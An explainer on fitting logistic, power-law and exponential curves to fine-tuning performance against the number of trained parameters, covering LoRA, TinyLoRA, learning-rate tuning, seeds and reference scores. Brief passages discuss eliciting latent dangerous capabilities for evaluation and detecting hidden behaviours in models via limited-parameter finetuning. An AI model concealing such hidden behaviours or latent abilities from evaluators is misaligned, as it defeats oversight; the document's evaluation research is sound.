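# Logistic, power-law and exponential fits of elicited performance against the number of trained parameters

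## Trained parameters, elicited performance and the curve between them

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually to improve it at a particular task. It can change every parameter in the model or only a few, and the score on the task generally rises with the number trained. Researchers have measured that rise from a single parameter up to several billion, but its shape is less settled. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports that a logistic (S-shaped) curve fits it. A power law or an exponential curve that levels off could also appear to fit a small number of points, and each curve implies something different about how little training it takes to bring out an ability.

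A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. During pretraining, developers adjust all of these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts today's leading models at more than a trillion parameters, pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, comes next and uses far less data to train a narrower range of behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

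The *trained parameter count*, N, is the number of parameters that training can change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, but a developer can also train only a hundred and freeze the rest. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way has an N of 100, though it still runs on all 8 billion. N is easy to confuse with the total count, partly because the better-known scaling laws for language models also plot performance against N but use it to mean the size of the whole model. In elicitation experiments, the model usually stays the same size while the number of trained parameters increases. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used an N as low as 1 for one family of models, while full fine-tuning of its 7B model had an N of 7,615,487,488.

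### Elicitation and teaching

Training only a hundred of a model's billions of parameters can be useful, and the usual explanation is that the model already had the ability. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish between *elicitation*, in which fine-tuning surfaces structure that the model already has but does not readily display, and *teaching*, in which it encodes structure that the model lacked.

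Their example of elicitation is the question "What is 2 + 2?" A pretrained model might continue with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are defensible. If the test accepts only "4", the model can score badly even if it is good at addition. A single example of the expected answer may be enough to show the model which kind of reply counts, which would raise its score sharply without teaching it any arithmetic.

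Training a model to recall identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology is an example of teaching. The ontology is a standard list of medical signs and symptoms, each with its own identifier, which can't be inferred from the symptom's name. If a model didn't learn in pretraining which identifier belongs to a symptom, prompting can't elicit it, and further training has to teach it.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked how fast models learned these same pairings during fine-tuning. The strongest predictor of fast learning was latent knowledge, meaning that the pretrained model held some trace of the correct identifier but did not reliably produce it when it always chose the most probable next token. So a real training set can elicit some facts and teach others, and the split varies from model to model.

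The score alone does not separate elicitation from teaching. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and both elicitation and teaching raise the score afterwards. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line with accessible support, the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. If a correct answer turns up once in a few hundred tries and the budget allows that many, training that makes it the usual answer is elicitation, however large the jump on the benchmark. Researchers can check this by sampling the model many times before training. However, the same training of the same model can count as teaching under a small budget and elicitation under a larger one, and Li and Liu concede that the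 boundary is relative in this way.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction between teaching and elicitation has measurable consequences. Donoway and colleagues, previewing a companion paper, say that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication changed a later task from teaching to elicitation and lowered their information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

### Performance gap recovered

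Raw scores are awkward to compare across tasks. A rise from 40 to 60 is nearly everything if full fine-tuning reaches 62, and rather less if it reaches 95. The usual remedy is to express the rise as a share of what full fine-tuning achieves, the *performance gap recovered* or PGR:

PGR = (score after training N parameters − untrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − untrained score)

Suppose a model scores 40 before fine-tuning and 80 after full fine-tuning, and training N parameters brings it to 60. The partial training has closed 20 points of the 40-point gap, so PGR is 50%. PGR would be 0% at a score of 40 and 100% at 80.

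The term PGR comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The floor there is the weak supervisor's score. In elicitation experiments it is the pretrained model's score before any fine-tuning, so PGR figures from the two kinds of experiment are not comparable, even though the formula looks the same.

PGR can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Morris and colleagues list one 7B model at 88.2 untrained, 91.8 after training 13 parameters and 91.7 after full fine-tuning, which gives a PGR of 103%. The extra 3% means little, because the whole gap is 3.5 points wide, so a single point of accuracy moves PGR by 29 points, and because the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores come from an earlier paper's experiments. Where full fine-tuning makes a model worse,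 the denominator is negative and PGR is no longer meaningful. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in the corresponding case, where the weak model outscores the ceiling.

A less visible problem is that the fully fine-tuned score depends on the amount of training data. The LessWrong post *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes methods that need no correct labels. With about 2,000 training examples, these methods closed most of the gap to a model fine-tuned on correct labels. With about 30,000 they no longer did, because fine-tuning on correct labels improved more than the unsupervised methods. According to the post, larger runs probably teach the model something new. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* cites a similar case, a math dataset on which performance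 kept improving with up to 14.3 million instructions, as the standard counterargument to the elicitation view.

In the example above, suppose more data lifts the fully fine-tuned score from 80 to 90. The partially trained model still scores 60 and its elicited ability hasn't changed, but its PGR falls from 50% to 40%. A PGR curve therefore describes elicitation cleanly only if the gains from full fine-tuning, which define 100% PGR, come mostly from elicitation.

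### Why the axis is logarithmic

On a linear axis one meter long, with 7.6 billion trained parameters at the right-hand end, a run that trained 100,352 parameters would sit about a hundredth of a millimeter from the left edge, and every smaller run would sit even closer. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step to the right multiplies N by the same factor. If the same meter starts at N = 1, a run with 13 trained parameters sits 11 centimeters along, one with 196 sits 23 centimeters along, and one with 100,352 sits just past the middle. The untrained model can't be plotted on this axis because zero has no logarithm, and it enters through the floor in the PGR formula instead.

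On a logarithmic axis of trained parameters (N), an S-shaped curve starts flat, where even a tenfold increase in N adds little, then rises steeply and flattens again near the fully fine-tuned score. A simple example is PGR = N/(N + 100), which gives 1% at one trained parameter, 9% at ten, 50% at a hundred, 91% at a thousand and 99% at ten thousand. The four tenfold steps add about 8, 41, 41 and 8 points. If the curve were a straight line on this axis, each step would add the same number of points.

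The curve looks S-shaped partly because the number of parameters is plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the same curve has no flat start. It is steepest at the beginning and then flattens, with the first hundred parameters adding 50 points, the next hundred 17 and the hundred after that 8. "S-shaped" therefore describes how performance changes with log N and does not imply a slow start as parameters are added one at a time.

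The logarithmic axis also clearly shows when an experiment has covered only part of the range. For the curve above, someone who measured nothing below N = 10,000 would see only the nearly flat top and could not tell an S from any other curve that levels off. This is a problem in practice because the most common method for training a small part of a model starts well above 10,000 parameters.

### LoRA and its floor

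The method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA but training changes only A and B. Implementations usually also multiply BA by a constant. The width of the thin matrices, called the *rank*, controls the number of trained parameters. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters than full fine-tuning for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which leaves around 17 million to train.

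Even at rank 1, the smallest possible rank, LoRA usually trains millions of parameters in a model of several billion. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, B is a single column of 4,096 numbers and A is a single row of 4,096, so LoRA trains 8,192 parameters for this matrix. It cannot train fewer, because the column and the row have to span the matrix. A model of several billion parameters has a couple of hundred such matrices, many of them larger than this one, and standard practice is to adapt them all. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's open models, Thinking Machines added up the dimensions of every weight matrix and got 3 million trained parameters at rank 1.

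That floor doesn't matter to ordinary users, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to see the shape of the curve. In reinforcement learning on math problems, Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA already matched full fine-tuning, so on those tasks even the smallest standard setting is already on the curve's plateau. The company had expected this because the training supplies so little information. Its training run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each graded attempt supplies one bit (right or wrong), the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters available.

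The interesting part of the curve may lie at much lower parameter counts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance gap. Training so few requires methods other than standard LoRA.

### The question for someone with a handful of scores

An experiment of this kind produces a short table of perhaps six to ten values of N, each with its PGR. The questions are which curve describes these points and what one can conclude from the fit.

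An information criterion scores each candidate curve on how closely it fits the data, with a penalty for each adjustable constant, because a curve with more of them can fit any set of points more closely, including the noise. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used one such criterion to choose between a straight line and a logistic curve for 1,270 sets of language-model scores, and the logistic scored better on 386 of them. The paper fitted the scores against model capability, so this result is not evidence about trained parameters. It does show that a logistic is not always the better choice, even for scores with a natural minimum and maximum. Where the logistic did score better than the straight line, the comparison does not show how it would have done against other curves that level off.

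Drawing conclusions from the curve is harder, and it matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. An evaluator who sees a low score wants to know whether the ability is missing or latent. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to find out, prompting and fine-tuning on the task. If training a few dozen parameters brings the score most of the way up, the ability was probably latent, and Donoway and colleagues argue that people with limited resources may be able to unlock a latent ability with very little data and compute. Forecasters can also use the curve, if it holds between and beyond the tested points, to estimate how many parameters a given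 score requires without training at every size.

The horizontal axis shows N, which measures the size of the change to the model but not the work needed to find it. The 13-parameter update that Morris and colleagues trained fits in 26 bytes. To find it, they ran a model of more than 7 billion parameters through 7,500 math problems three times, with four attempts at each problem in each pass, which comes to 90,000 graded solutions.

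## Measuring performance at each parameter count

To plot one point on the curve, researchers train N of a model's parameters and score the model on held-out problems. They usually repeat this with several learning rates and random seeds. To convert the result into a PGR, they also need the scores of the untrained and the fully fine-tuned model. Each choice in this procedure can move the point, and some matter more at small N than at large N, so they can change the curve's shape as well as its height.

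### Which parameters to train

The simplest approach is to train N randomly chosen parameters and freeze the rest, as in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. With 10 to 100 random parameters, training recovered at most half of the performance gap, and possibly much less for some models or tasks. With thousands to tens of thousands, it recovered 95%. The study treats these counts as upper bounds on the minimum number needed, because a better-chosen set might reach the same score with fewer parameters.

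The study reports the same relationship across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families. It reports that the relationship also holds for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, and when models use more computation to answer. The abstract does not name the models or tasks, or give the tested values of N or the number of repeated runs. Readers therefore can't determine from the headline figures how many points fell on the steep part of any one curve.

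*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Donoway, looked for hidden behaviors, meaning tendencies that a model shows only in unusual contexts. It trained a uniformly random fraction of the available parameters on examples of the suspected behavior. For the larger models, the available parameters were the entries of a LoRA adapter's two matrices, A and B.

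When N is very small, choosing parameters at random inside a LoRA adapter can leave many of them with no effect. LoRA normally starts with every entry of B at zero, so that the product BA is zero and training begins from the unchanged model. An entry of A then has no effect until training has changed an entry in the matching column of B. If a researcher makes ten random entries trainable across a couple of hundred pairs of matrices, most of those in A will have no trainable entry in the matching column of B, so they cannot affect the model. The nominal N is ten, but perhaps only five of those parameters have any effect. The problem fades as N grows, so it lowers the left end of the curve without affecting the right end.

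Morris and colleagues avoided it with a different method, TinyLoRA, which builds on an earlier one called LoRA-XS. Both start from the singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a weight matrix W into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest directions, freezes them, and trains only a small r × r grid of numbers, R, that recombines them:

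W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

Here U, Σ and V hold the frozen directions and their strengths. At r = 1, the grid is a single number, so LoRA-XS can train one parameter per weight matrix, while ordinary LoRA would need thousands. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers with seven such matrices in each, so the total is still 560 parameters.

TinyLoRA goes lower in two steps. It first replaces the trained grid with a weighted sum of fixed random grids:

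R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ

Training changes only the u weights v₁ to vᵤ; the random grids stay fixed. TinyLoRA lets several weight matrices share the same u weights. If all the adapted matrices share them, the whole model has u trained parameters, and u can be one. Changing that one parameter moves every adapted matrix, each along its own fixed random direction.

N = 1 means something different in each method. Training one parameter picked at random from a weight matrix changes one entry out of billions, while training one TinyLoRA parameter changes nearly all of them in a coordinated way. There is no reason to expect both to recover the same share of the gap, so a count from one method can't be used in place of a count from the other.

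A single curve can also mix methods. Morris and colleagues used TinyLoRA for roughly 1 to 1,000 parameters, LoRA-XS from there to a million, and ordinary LoRA above a million. With reinforcement learning, the 7B model's scores changed fairly smoothly across both switches between methods, but on the smallest model LoRA-XS clearly beat LoRA. With supervised fine-tuning, scores changed less smoothly at the switch from LoRA-XS to LoRA, even on the 7B model. Anyone fitting a curve through all three ranges should check whether a bend near a switch comes from the change in N or the change of method.

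Settings within one method also affect performance. Morris and colleagues found that keeping two frozen directions per matrix worked better than keeping more, that less sharing between matrices generally helped, and that storing each parameter in 32 bits beat 16 bits even after allowing for the doubled size. Researchers need to keep these settings fixed across the grid, or at least report any changes.

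Researchers can compare methods fairly by matching their parameter counts. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) gave ordinary LoRA 967,680 trained parameters on a Qwen model and gave two methods that work in a fixed subspace 972,352 each. The counts differ by about half a percent, so a difference in score has to come from which parameters the method trains or how it trains them.

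### Which values of N

The tested values should be roughly evenly spaced in log N because the curve is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The range they need to cover depends on where the curve bends. Suppose a model recovers half the gap at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, which is 100 times as many. If the S-curve is symmetric on this axis, it reaches 5% at one hundredth of the midpoint, or N = 1. Two values per factor of ten, from 1 to 10,000, would give nine points and cover both bends.

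If the model instead recovers half the gap at 10 parameters and still needs 10,000 for 95%, the 5% point falls at N = 0.01, which no one can test. The curve would already be at about 27% with one trained parameter, so the data would lack the lower bend and look like any other curve that rises and levels off. Both this case and the previous one fit the headline figures from the NeurIPS study.

The model's architecture also restricts the choice of parameter counts. The 7B Qwen2.5 model has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices each, or 196 in total. Morris and colleagues list sizes of 13, 49, 196, 392, 6,272 and 100,352 for it. These are 196 divided by 16 (rounded up) and by 4, then multiplied by 1, 2, 32 and 512. There are no measurements between 392 and 6,272, so the shape of the curve is unknown across that sixteenfold range.

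Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used a denser grid at small parameter counts. They ran TinyLoRA with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 parameters, then LoRA-XS and LoRA at ranks 1, 2, 8 and 32, reaching tens of millions of parameters. They shared parameters across the whole network at every TinyLoRA size so that the amount of sharing did not vary with N.

### Training method and data

The training method can matter more than the number of trained parameters. Morris and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on the GSM8K word problems with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that grades each solution relative to others for the same problem. The model scored 76% before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83% and 84%.

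Morris and colleagues report that the 13-parameter model scored within 5% of full fine-tuning, which implies a fully fine-tuned score of about 96%. Reinforcement learning closed 75% of the gap to that score with 13 parameters and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning closed 35% and 40%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. The midpoints of the two methods' curves are therefore far apart on the log axis, even though the model, task and adapters are the same.

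Morris and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the difference. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. A very small adapter can store little of this information. Reinforcement learning supplies at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the answer was correct.

A later result suggests that the amount of information is only part of the explanation. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a strong teacher model, then used it to train a TinyLoRA student. The student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher supplied a training signal for every token. On math problems, this gave about 10% higher training rewards than direct reinforcement learning with the same number of steps. A signal for every token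 carries far more information than one grade per solution, yet the small adapter did better with it. Training on solutions the model would not have written itself may instead be what hurts supervised fine-tuning at small N. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised runs used such solutions and that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

The search procedure can also change the performance measured at each parameter count. Because they had only a few parameters to set, Kulkarni and colleagues could replace gradient-based training with a method called LlMBO. It proposes parameter values, loads them into the model, counts how many problems the model solves in a random batch, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next values. They compared LlMBO with GRPO on the same adapters, using the same training data and the same number of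 generated solutions.

On the 7B Qwen2.5 base model with two trained parameters, LlMBO scored 4.9 points higher than GRPO on GSM8K and 4.8 points higher on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. Both methods used the same adapter and the same N, so GRPO had not found the best setting of those two parameters. Each point on the curve is therefore a lower bound on the performance N parameters can reach. Because a small number of parameters is easier to search well, better search methods may raise published curves more at small N than at large N.

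The training data should stay the same at every N, including for full fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* describes limits on how much predictive information a model can compress from data into a given number of trained parameters. According to its abstract, the trade-off between data and parameter count predicts when methods such as LoRA will fall short of full fine-tuning. A small adapter may match full fine-tuning on a few hundred examples but trail it on a hundred thousand, in which case more data would stretch the curve toward larger N.

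### Differences between model families

Morris and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models needed roughly a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama 3 models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved on its untrained score, and with about 500 it reached 85% on GSM8K. Among the 3B models, with 100 trained parameters, Llama scored 60% and Qwen averaged 74%. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, in which case part of its fast improvement reflects familiarity with this kind of test.

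The comparison by Kulkarni and colleagues, which covers ten models from four families and 2,098 training runs, also shows a difference between Qwen and other models. With two trained parameters, LlMBO's advantage on GSM8K was 4.9 points on the Qwen base model, 0.2 points on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and zero on Llama-3.1-8B. MATH-500 showed the same pattern. A difference near zero could mean that both methods found the best setting, or that little improvement is available to either method with only two parameters. The earlier result for Llama makes the second explanation more plausible, at least for that model.

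This is consistent with the NeurIPS study's claim that one relationship holds across families, because two models can both follow an S-curve with midpoints a factor of ten apart. However, researchers should fit each model separately. If one model's performance rises mostly between 1 and 100 parameters and another's between 10 and 1,000, their average rises more gradually than either, and a curve fitted to the average describes neither model.

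Model size shifts the curve too. In the Qwen2.5 family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute numbers, to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned performance. Small updates improved only the larger models. Reporting N as a fraction of the model's total parameters would exaggerate this trend, because the total grows as the required N shrinks.

### Retuning the learning rate

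The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. It deserves the most attention of these choices because the best rate depends on N, and a poorly chosen rate can by itself make the performance curve S-shaped.

Kulkarni and colleagues point out that under Adam, the usual optimization algorithm, each parameter moves by at most about the learning rate η per step, and so by at most about ηS after S steps. If N parameters all move this far, the model ends up at most about ηS√N from its starting point. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 350 steps, each parameter can move at most about 0.0035, so the model can move at most about 0.35 with 10,000 parameters, 0.035 with 100, and 0.0035 with one.

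If the useful setting lies about 0.3 away in each case, the run with 10,000 parameters can reach it and the smaller runs cannot. Their scores stay near the untrained level however much ability the model has, which looks like the flat lower part of an S-curve on the plot. A tenfold higher learning rate would let the run with 100 parameters reach the setting, but it might make the run with 10,000 unstable. The distance to a useful setting varies with the adapter, so the square root is only a guide, but it shows why using one learning rate for every run tends to lower scores at small N.

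Morris and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each parameter count. They tried seven values from 0.0000001 to 0.0002 and kept the one with the best average performance over three random seeds, so each point on the curve required 21 training runs.

Kane and colleagues, by contrast, list a single learning rate, 0.0002, for one set of experiments in which they trained from 0.5% to 100% of the adapter. They generally trained for 100 steps. By the formula above, a run that trains 0.5% of the parameters can move the weights only a fourteenth as far as a run that trains all of them. Kane and colleagues report that models learned nothing when too few parameters were trained. Yet even 0.5% of a rank-16 adapter on their 14-billion-parameter model is around 300,000 parameters, if the adapter covers every weight matrix. In the NeurIPS study, tens of thousands were enough to close 95% of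 the gap.

The two results can both be right because the tasks are different, but the fixed rate and the short training may explain part of the contrast. These settings do not undermine Kane and colleagues' comparison of a suspect model with a control at the same fraction, because both models had the same handicap. They are a problem only if someone infers the shape of the curve from such runs.

In experiments on subliminal learning, the trend across LoRA ranks depended on the learning rate. Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on number sequences written by another model with that trait. When all ranks shared a learning rate of 0.0002, the trait came through most strongly at middling ranks, and weakly or not at all at low and high ones. When researchers chose the best rate for each rank, the low ranks acquired the trait too, and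 the peak at middling ranks disappeared. A curve fitted to the original results would therefore have reflected the effect of the learning rate.

In the same experiments, models fully fine-tuned on 10,000 examples stayed at the untrained level at every learning rate tested, while models trained with low-rank adapters acquired the trait. PGR would therefore have had a denominator of about zero. Fully fine-tuned models did acquire the trait when trained on far more examples. The researchers also had a second model check the trained models' writing and discarded any that had become incoherent, a sensible precaution when a sweep includes high learning rates.

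A sweep can still miss the best learning rate if its range is too narrow. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), an adapter method called HRA did best at the highest rate tested, 0.001, at all three sizes tested on a Llama model. When a follow-up added 0.003 and 0.01, the two smaller sizes did best at 0.003. The largest still did best at 0.001, and all three of its runs at 0.01 diverged. The best rate therefore depended on size, which the original grid had hidden. If the best rate is at the edge of the grid, that is a reason to extend the grid before fitting any curves.

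Full fine-tuning needs its own learning-rate sweep because its best rate is usually much lower than LoRA's. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. With separate rates, LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training 3 to 13% as many parameters. A poorly tuned full fine-tuning baseline would have inflated that percentage. In *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026), a large adapter on an image model matched full training of the same matrices when both used the same rate. When each used its own best rate, full training improved and the adapter's loss was slightly higher in every seed, so the paper claims equivalence only for the shared rate.

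Choosing the best of several rates adds a small bias. Suppose that seven rates work equally well and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of three seeds then has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the best of seven such averages will be about 0.8 points too high. That inflates PGR by 4 percentage points if the gap is 20 points, and by 22 if the gap is 3.5 points. The remedy is to choose the rate on one set of problems and report the score on another, as *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* did with a separate development set.

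### Repeated runs and the test set

Two training runs with the same N and learning rate can end with different scores, because the random seed determines the order of the training examples and often the adapter's starting values. When the method picks parameters at random, the seed also determines which ones it picks. That choice could easily matter more than anything else in the run when only 10 parameters out of billions are trained, but it should matter less with 10,000, because good and bad picks average out. Scores are therefore likely to be noisier at small N, and a fit that weights all points equally will give those points too much weight.

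Three seeds per point is typical. Morris and colleagues used three, and Kane and colleagues used three to five. That is enough to estimate an average if the scores cluster around it, but they may not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied tasks on which performance seems to jump as models grow. They found that scores could be bimodal across seeds, with some runs succeeding, others failing, and few landing in between. The probability of success, however, changed steadily with scale.

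Their experiments did not vary the number of trained parameters, but the same thing could happen here. Suppose that at some N a run is equally likely to recover 10% or 90% of the gap. The true average is 50%, but the average of three seeds will be 10%, 37%, 63% or 90%, and a quarter of the time it will be one of the two extremes. If the chance of success rises gradually with log N, the averages will form a smooth S-curve even though each run either works or doesn't. Plotting each run separately shows this, whereas averages with error bars can hide it.

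The test set also adds noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score of 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports AIME scores for a 7B Qwen2.5 model before training and after full fine-tuning. With a single attempt per problem, the score rose from 3.3% to 20.0%. Averaged over 32 attempts, it rose from 0.3% to 15.6%.

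Those two pairs of scores give very different values of PGR. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter model scored 16.0% on AIME, which recovers 76% of the gap between the single-attempt references but 103% of the gap between the 32-attempt references. On a test this small, the references need as many repeated attempts as the partly trained models.

Part of the difference between Zeng and colleagues' two untrained scores comes from decoding, the rule for choosing each token of the answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answer varies between attempts. Zeng and colleagues used greedy decoding for the untrained models' single-attempt scores and sampling for all the trained ones, so their improvement combines the effects of training and decoding. Training that makes a model more confident can raise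 its sampled score much more than its greedy score.

The choice of decoding method can reverse a comparison. LlMBO's 4.9-point lead on GSM8K with two parameters was measured on sampled answers. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained LlMBO for greedy accuracy and scored greedy answers, GRPO led by 1.0 point on the same model. They evaluated all their models with the same software and reported both kinds of score, so readers can use either one throughout.

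### The two reference scores

An error in the untrained or fully fine-tuned score shifts every point on the curve, while noise in any other score shifts only one. Studies also use these two scores differently. Kane and colleagues divide the partly trained model's score by the fully trained model's score without subtracting the untrained score. If a model scores 40 before training, 60 with partial training and 80 with full training, their ratio is 75%, while PGR is 50%. The two measures agree when the untrained score is zero, which is roughly true for behaviors that a model almost never shows. They differ on most capability benchmarks, where a curve fitted to the ratio starts well above zero.

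The results from Morris and colleagues show how much PGR depends on the untrained score. In their text, the 7B Qwen2.5-Instruct model scores 76% on GSM8K before training, but in their table of math benchmark results, a model with the same name scores 88.2%. The table below gives PGR for each untrained score. Both calculations use the text's other figures, which are 96% for full fine-tuning and a 4% gain from training a single parameter, interpreted here as 4 percentage points.

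| Trained parameters | GSM8K score | PGR if untrained score is 76% | PGR if untrained score is 88.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | −105% |
| 13 | 91% | 75% | 36% |
| 120 | 95% | 95% | 87% |

With the lower untrained score, the points rise steadily from 20% to 95%. With the higher one, the first point is far below zero, and no curve that stays between 0 and 100% can pass near it. The trained models' scores are the same in both columns. The results table uses its own fully fine-tuned score of 91.7%, which gives a PGR of 103% for 13 parameters.

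The two untrained scores must differ because of the model or how it was tested, and there is some evidence for each. The figures in the text come from training on GSM8K and those in the table from training on a harder set of problems, but neither training run could affect an untrained model's score.

Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned rows of their table from Zeng and colleagues. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports identical figures on all six benchmarks for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has only been pretrained, whereas the Instruct version has also been trained to follow instructions. Either the table mislabels the model, or it compares one model's scores after small updates with reference scores from another model.

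The 3B results suggest a difference in testing. The table gives the untrained 3B Instruct model 76.0% on GSM8K. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues describe training the same model to 70% as an improvement of more than 10 points, which puts its untrained score below 60%. This gap is at least as large as the one for the 7B model and runs in the same direction. A different prompt, decoding rule or method of extracting the final answer could cause it. But the text also gives 76% for the 7B model, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong place. The paper does not describe the evaluation of the untrained models in enough detail to decide between these explanations.

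If prompts are the cause, two careful studies of the same model could find different curve shapes for that reason alone. A model can lose points just for the format of its answers, as with the question "What is 2 + 2?" A good prompt can fix that before any training starts, and training a handful of parameters may fix it too. With a poor prompt, the curve therefore includes the gain from learning the format, probably at very small N. A good prompt makes that gain part of the untrained score, so the curve starts rising at a larger N and may rise more slowly.

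The fully fine-tuned score can be too low for a similar reason. Zeng and colleagues trained all their models with the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which suited their aim of comparing models. Morris and colleagues then compared those scores with the scores of small adapters, for which they had chosen the best of seven learning rates. The gap is only 3.5 points, so this difference in tuning alone could push PGR past 100%.

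It is safest to measure both references again with the same model files, prompt, decoding rule and answer extraction as every partly trained model. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* uses the same prompt and answer-extraction rule for the untrained model and every trained one within each benchmark. Re-testing the untrained model requires no training. Repeating full fine-tuning takes more compute, but every point on the curve depends on its score as well as the untrained model's. Publishing raw scores alongside PGR also lets others recompute the curve if a reference later turns out to be wrong.

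## The candidate curves and where they differ

Once every tested N has a PGR, six curves are worth fitting to the points and comparing. The formulas below give PGR as a fraction, so 0.5 means 50%, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x, with e ≈ 2.718.

| Curve | PGR | Meaning of the constants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log N | N^k / (N^k + N50^k) | N50 is the N at which PGR is 50%; k sets the steepness |
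| Unbounded power law | aN^b | a is PGR at N = 1; b sets how fast it grows |
| Power-law approach | 1 − cN^(−α) | c is the remaining gap at N = 1; α sets how fast it shrinks |
| Saturating exponential | A(1 − exp(−N/τ)) | A is the ceiling; τ is the N at which PGR is 63% of A |
| Stretched exponential | 1 − exp(−(N/τ)^β) | τ is the N at which PGR is 63%; β sets the steepness |
| Straight line in log N | a + b log₁₀ N | a is PGR at N = 1; b is the gain per tenfold increase in N |

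In the logistic, the ratio of the recovered gap to the remaining gap, PGR/(1 − PGR), equals (N/N50)^k, so each tenfold increase in N multiplies the ratio by 10^k. The earlier example, N/(N + 100), is a logistic with N50 = 100 and k = 1, so the ratio is 1 at a hundred parameters, 10 at a thousand and 100 at ten thousand. Plotted against log N, the curve is a symmetric S that is steepest at a PGR of 50%, and a smaller k spreads the rise over more of the axis. On logarithmic axes, the ratio plotted against N is a straight line with slope k, which gives a quick visual check, although points with a PGR at or below 0% or at or above 100% must be left off.

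The unbounded power law bends upward on the log axis and never levels off, because each tenfold increase in N multiplies PGR by the same factor. At best it can describe the lower part of an S-shaped curve. The power-law approach to 1 is steep on the left and then flattens, with each tenfold increase in N dividing the remaining gap by the same factor. It has no flat start, and at small enough N it falls below zero.

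Under the saturating exponential, each additional block of 50 parameters, for example, closes the same share of the remaining gap to the ceiling. On a linear axis, the curve rises fast and then flattens. On a log axis, it is S-shaped like the logistic, is steepest at N = τ, and rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling as N increases by a factor of about 22. An S-shaped plot on a log axis is therefore not enough to identify a logistic.

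The stretched exponential reduces to the plain exponential when β = 1 and the ceiling is 1. With β below 1, the rise spreads over more of the log axis, but the steepest point stays at 63%. The straight line never levels off, so it predicts a negative PGR at small enough N and a PGR above 100% at large enough N.

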